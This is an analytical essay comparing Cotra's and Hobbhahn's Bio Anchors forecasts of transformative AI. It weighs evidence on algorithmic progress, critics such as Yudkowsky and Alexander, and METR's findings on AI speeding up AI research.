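If an estimate based on the brain fixes the model's size, the Chinchilla result makes TAI later, which is how Cotra interpreted it. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter. If each token counts as one data point, the same ratio would give Cotra's central model of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters about nine times as much data as her formula does. In the medium horizon example, the extra data moves the date from 2043 to about 2051.

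The opposite reading, based on what a model can do, is that a more efficient training method cannot be a reason to expect TAI later. Developers could still use the recipe that predates Chinchilla, so discovering a better one can only reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

Which reading is right depends on whether brains balance size against data as Chinchilla recommends. An animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, and both are hard. Evolution may therefore have built brains that are too large for the data they receive, and a developer with plenty of data could match them with a much smaller model. This is Hobbhahn's argument, and Chinchilla gives it some support. Chinchilla also increases the effect of his change, because if data grows in step with parameters, lowering the model's computing speed by 1.5 OOMs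 cuts training compute 1,000-fold instead of 500-fold.

One reply is that a larger network learns more from each new example, and quick learning may be much of what makes people intelligent. Another is that people choose what to study and learn from carefully selected material, so a result about text scraped from the internet may not apply to them. A third is that if evolution counts as a kind of training, brains have had far more data than one lifetime provides.

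These replies are a problem mainly for someone who expects a transformative model to learn like a person. They matter less if Cotra is right that a model can transform AI research without learning new skills efficiently, because a small model trained on a huge amount of code might then be enough. Her revision therefore makes the more optimistic reading of Chinchilla easier to accept. Still, on Hobbhahn's inputs, the extra data needed to train his smaller model at Chinchilla's ratio delays the combined date by two years, from 2034 to 2036. On Cotra's inputs, the delay is seven years.

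### Where their forecasts went next

Both forecasters later moved to earlier dates. By December 2023 Hobbhahn thought even his aggressive version was too slow, and his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier. He was less sure about TAI because he had conflicting views about the economic effects of powerful AI. He credited several of his revisions to arguments by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He also put substantial probability on AI that could automate most current jobs before 2026, which did not happen.

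Cotra has not moved as far. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about a panel she was on. The moderator asked who thought AI would more likely than not be able to do everything humans can do by 2030, and seven or eight panellists raised their hands, but she did not. Separately, she gave 2031 or 2032 as her median for a milestone well short of TAI.

Cotra's more recent forecasts use a different milestone, a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), she thought this plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she called it more likely than not within ten years and said it could well come sooner. Such a population would surely count as transformative, so her median for TAI can hardly be later than about 2036.

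In January 2026 Cotra made predictions for the year, including a 10% chance of near-complete automation of AI research. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

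## Which critics and which inputs have held up since?

### How fast have methods improved?

Cotra's assumed halving times mean that better methods make each FLOP 1.2 to 1.4 times as effective every year. Hobbhahn's best guess is equivalent to 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, and his aggressive version to 1.7 to 2. In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a yearly gain of almost 3 times. By that estimate, Hobbhahn was right to raise Cotra's figure, but even his aggressive version was too low.

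Ho has since become less sure of the rate. In a February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he found estimates with error bars running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess, counting all stages of training, was 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Researchers have to infer the rate from released models, whose training compute is often secret. Ho's 2024 paper also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that dropping this assumption might make growth up to nine times slower.

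Some of the highest figures for algorithmic progress measure how fast developers can catch up to existing models, while Bio Anchors is about reaching a level of capability that no model has reached before. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level falls. Developers can reduce that compute by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, but this doesn't help anyone reach a new level.

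Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead ran experiments in which they trained small language models with old and new methods and compared how much compute each needed for the same result. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, whose advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to training runs of the size used in 2023, they estimated that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. They attribute most of this gain to the transformer and to the better balance of data and parameters that DeepMind found with Chinchilla. Ho points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

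The largest gain in these studies came from the switch to transformers, which date from 2017. Cotra's compute requirements already assume the methods of 2020, so that gain doesn't reduce them. The switch accounts for 352-fold of the total that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, which leaves roughly tenfold for everything else. If all of that tenfold gain came between 2017 and 2023, it amounts to less than 1.5 times a year, close to the top of Cotra's range. But their total leaves out better training data and everything developers do to a model after its initial training.

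*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) covers more suitable years. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of openly published training recipes and public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, which is inside Hobbhahn's best-guess range. However, the runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and careful filtering may help small models more than large ones. The experiment also excluded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. That method has produced many of the gains since 2024.

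So whether Hobbhahn guessed low depends on what counts as a better method. Bio Anchors requires an estimate of the total fall in the compute needed for a given result, whatever the cause, so the broad measures are more relevant, and most of them are above his range. The experiments expose a different weakness in both his version and Cotra's, which treat spending and algorithmic progress as separate trends. If much of the algorithmic gain appears only in larger training runs, progress in methods would also slow once budgets stopped growing, and the late dates in both forecasts should be even later.

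### How much of the error does this one input explain?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress for most of the gap between her date and current expectations. In his view, she got the framework right and came close on spending and hardware, but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when they improved by 200%. He suggests that her main source misled her because it measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the savings. He credits Hobbhahn with expecting faster progress, though Hobbhahn had two more years of data. He also credits him with warning that using single values for the trends made the model overconfident.

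Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 recalculation of Davidson's version of the model. Crox raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5 to about 12 times a year, where effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Together with a further change, this moved full automation of the economy from around 2040 to around 2030. Alexander gives the two growth rates as 3.6 and 10.7. Cotra's long-run trends imply 2.3 to 2.6, which is consistent with Crox's 2.5. Alexander's 3.6 might reflect the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to grow unusually fast, or it might be a mistake, since he gives the same number for the actual growth of physical compute alone.

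Crox's further change weakens Alexander's diagnosis, because lowering the compute requirement brought the date forward more than faster growth did, as it had in Hobbhahn's adjustments. Crox estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, so he lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. That change alone moved the date to 2032, while faster growth alone moved it only to late 2034. The two together gave late 2028. The figure of 2030 is his average over several scenarios.

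Raising the rate at which methods improve would not have been enough to fix Cotra's forecast, because she also capped the total gain. If methods improve threefold a year from 2020, the medium horizon anchor reaches its cap of three orders of magnitude in 2026, and in the simplified calculation the compute still becomes affordable in 2043. Without the cap, the date is 2032, or 2028 if the model also needs 1.5 orders of magnitude less computing speed, as Hobbhahn assumed. By 2032 the compute requirement would have fallen almost 800,000-fold. Alexander's claim that correcting this one input would have brought Cotra very close is true only if the caps are also removed.

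The blogger Nostalgebraist warned early on that an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses. His main example was Moore's law, which has not been the problem so far, but he also mentioned algorithmic progress in passing.

### Is brain compute relevant to the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the Bio Anchors method as well as its inputs. He argued that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence so differently that we can infer almost nothing about the resources researchers will need from those evolution used. He also expected new ideas to make the calculation obsolete. Nobody could have predicted the first aeroplane by extrapolating the cost of the machines of 1900, and a model that assumes a steady fall in the compute required does not capture that kind of insight.

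Karnofsky answered that Bio Anchors mainly sets a rough bound. If evolution produced intelligence with a certain amount of computation, it is reasonable to guess that deliberate research will need no more, however different the two processes are. One reader asked what would change if the evolution anchor were 10⁶⁰ FLOP, since even the published figure is far out of reach. Others replied that if we learn that a huge amount of compute would be enough, it becomes more likely that a smaller amount would be too.

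That defence supports a fairly modest conclusion, such as that TAI is more likely this century than someone with no view would think. It cannot justify a median of 2050, or of 2036, because a median depends on how far below the bound the requirement lies. Hobbhahn accepts part of Yudkowsky's objection when he says brains evolved under limits that do not apply to AI. But he still puts the model's computing speed at a third of a brain's, so his date depends on that comparison being accurate to within about an order of magnitude.

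Some of the anchors can now be partly tested. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since then, as Alexander reports, the largest runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. Patel and Han's slower rate of improvement in methods gives about 3 × 10²⁷. The median of the lifetime anchor, 10²⁸, lies between the two, yet the economy has not been transformed. This counts against Hobbhahn's decision to double the anchor's weight, but it does not refute the anchor, because the anchor covers a wide range of values and models take time to affect the economy.

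Alexander thinks recent models rule out the short horizon anchor as well, because they already complete tasks that take people seconds or hours but are not yet AGI. This confuses two kinds of horizon. He is using the one measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months. Cotra's horizon describes how a model is trained, so a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, may still complete tasks that take people hours. METR's trend therefore fits the short horizon anchor better than Alexander allows, although training on longer tasks has also contributed to the trend.

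The dispute over new ideas is now about test-time compute, the extra computation a model does while it works on an answer. Alexander describes its arrival in 2024 as a kink in the trend, too small to count as the upheaval Yudkowsky expected. According to a 2026 rebuttal, it was such an upheaval. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up.

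Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the factual part of the rebuttal. Three of the four measures it examined showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which rely on test-time compute. But Epoch has also estimated, in a figure Gundlach and colleagues cite, that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in initial training compute. A tenfold increase covers one of the nearly eight orders of magnitude between the medium horizon anchor's 2020 requirement and what a developer could afford in 2025. Cotra's framework can count a gain of that size as algorithmic progress, but it omits the added cost of test-time compute, which makes each answer more expensive, because Bio Anchors counts only the cost of training.

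The same rebuttal includes an objection to Alexander's remark that the extreme anchors cancel out. Averaging helps when each estimate is a noisy but sensible attempt to measure the same quantity. If the reasoning behind the extremes is bad, their symmetry is no reason to trust the middle.

Yudkowsky's broader prediction has held up so far. He expected TAI before 2050 even if deep learning proved too slow, because researchers would then look for something better. Alexander agrees that this reasoning was sound, though he thinks deep learning succeeded on its own. But Yudkowsky offered no method that would have given 2030 rather than 2040, so his argument cannot replace the model for anyone who needs a date.

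### Do forecasters pick inputs that fit their intuitions?

Kokotajlo, the forecaster whose arguments later influenced Hobbhahn, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster must start with an intuition and then look for inputs that match it. Kokotajlo replied that he did not think he had done this, and that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people fit models to what they already believe, but he sees models as tools for stating, refining and sometimes changing intuitions.

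The charge applies to long timelines too. Karnofsky acknowledged that he and Cotra tended to adjust their own forecasts later because they felt the burden of proof lay with anyone predicting TAI soon. The slower rate of algorithmic progress that Cotra assumed came from a similar adjustment. But she had few studies to choose from, and even the unadjusted rate in her main source was only 1.7 times a year.

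Hobbhahn says he gathered his disagreements before he saw how they changed the date, but nobody else can verify this. He included slower hardware, the one change that went against his conclusion, which is some evidence of good faith. The rate of algorithmic progress he assumed has also held up better than Cotra's on the broader measures. The charge is strongest for the model's computing speed, because that input does most to bring his date forward, it rests on a general argument about brains, and nobody has measured it since. He also gave weight to the short timelines of people who work on AI full time, so their intuitions directly affected his forecast.

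### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

Hobbhahn predicted faster progress partly because he expected AI to increasingly help improve AI. The most detailed evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees at Anthropic. They concluded that the company's Claude models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

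Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of the speedup as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

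OpenAI shows some signs of the same effect. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI takes this as a sign of help from AI, but the figures cover only one codebase, and more code does not necessarily mean that the models themselves improve faster.

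METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a statement in which Anthropic credited an earlier jump, with its Mythos Preview model, to human research. AI assistance can therefore explain little of the fast progress between 2020 and 2025. Hobbhahn was right that AI assistance would speed up progress, but other causes made his rate look accurate before it did.

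In Tadepalli's model, the effect can sustain itself without extra compute or researchers only if AI both takes over more research tasks and does more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already performs. For each, he estimates how many times the gain doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both numbers must exceed one, or progress eventually slows. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and the acceleration sustained itself in 49% of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. Cotra and Hobbhahn disagreed about much the same quantity. The model leaves out the compute needed for training runs and experiments, and Ho expects a shortage of it to slow progress substantially.

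### How have Hobbhahn's forecasts done?

His most testable early claim is the 15% chance, in the aggressive version, that one more order of magnitude of compute would make TAI possible before 2025. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so developers would have achieved that tenfold increase in about a year and a half. None of the resulting models had transformed the economy by late 2026. The hypothesis looks wrong in that simple form, but he had given it an 85% chance of being wrong. Nobody can test whether a cleverer team could have built TAI with the compute of 2024.

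Hobbhahn's December 2023 forecast about AI automating most jobs before 2026 is easier to judge. By Alexander's account, models in February 2026 were still progressing through tasks that take people hours and were far from doing most jobs unaided. This counts against Hobbhahn, but we can't say how much, because he spoke only of "substantial probability". His median date for AGI, 2030 or earlier, remains open, and people may disagree then about whether the forecast has come true.

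The dates from his version of Bio Anchors are harder to grade because they estimate when somebody could train a transformative model, not when somebody will. If TAI arrives before 2036, enough compute was available by then. If it does not, there may have been too little compute, or developers may have had enough and not known how to use it.
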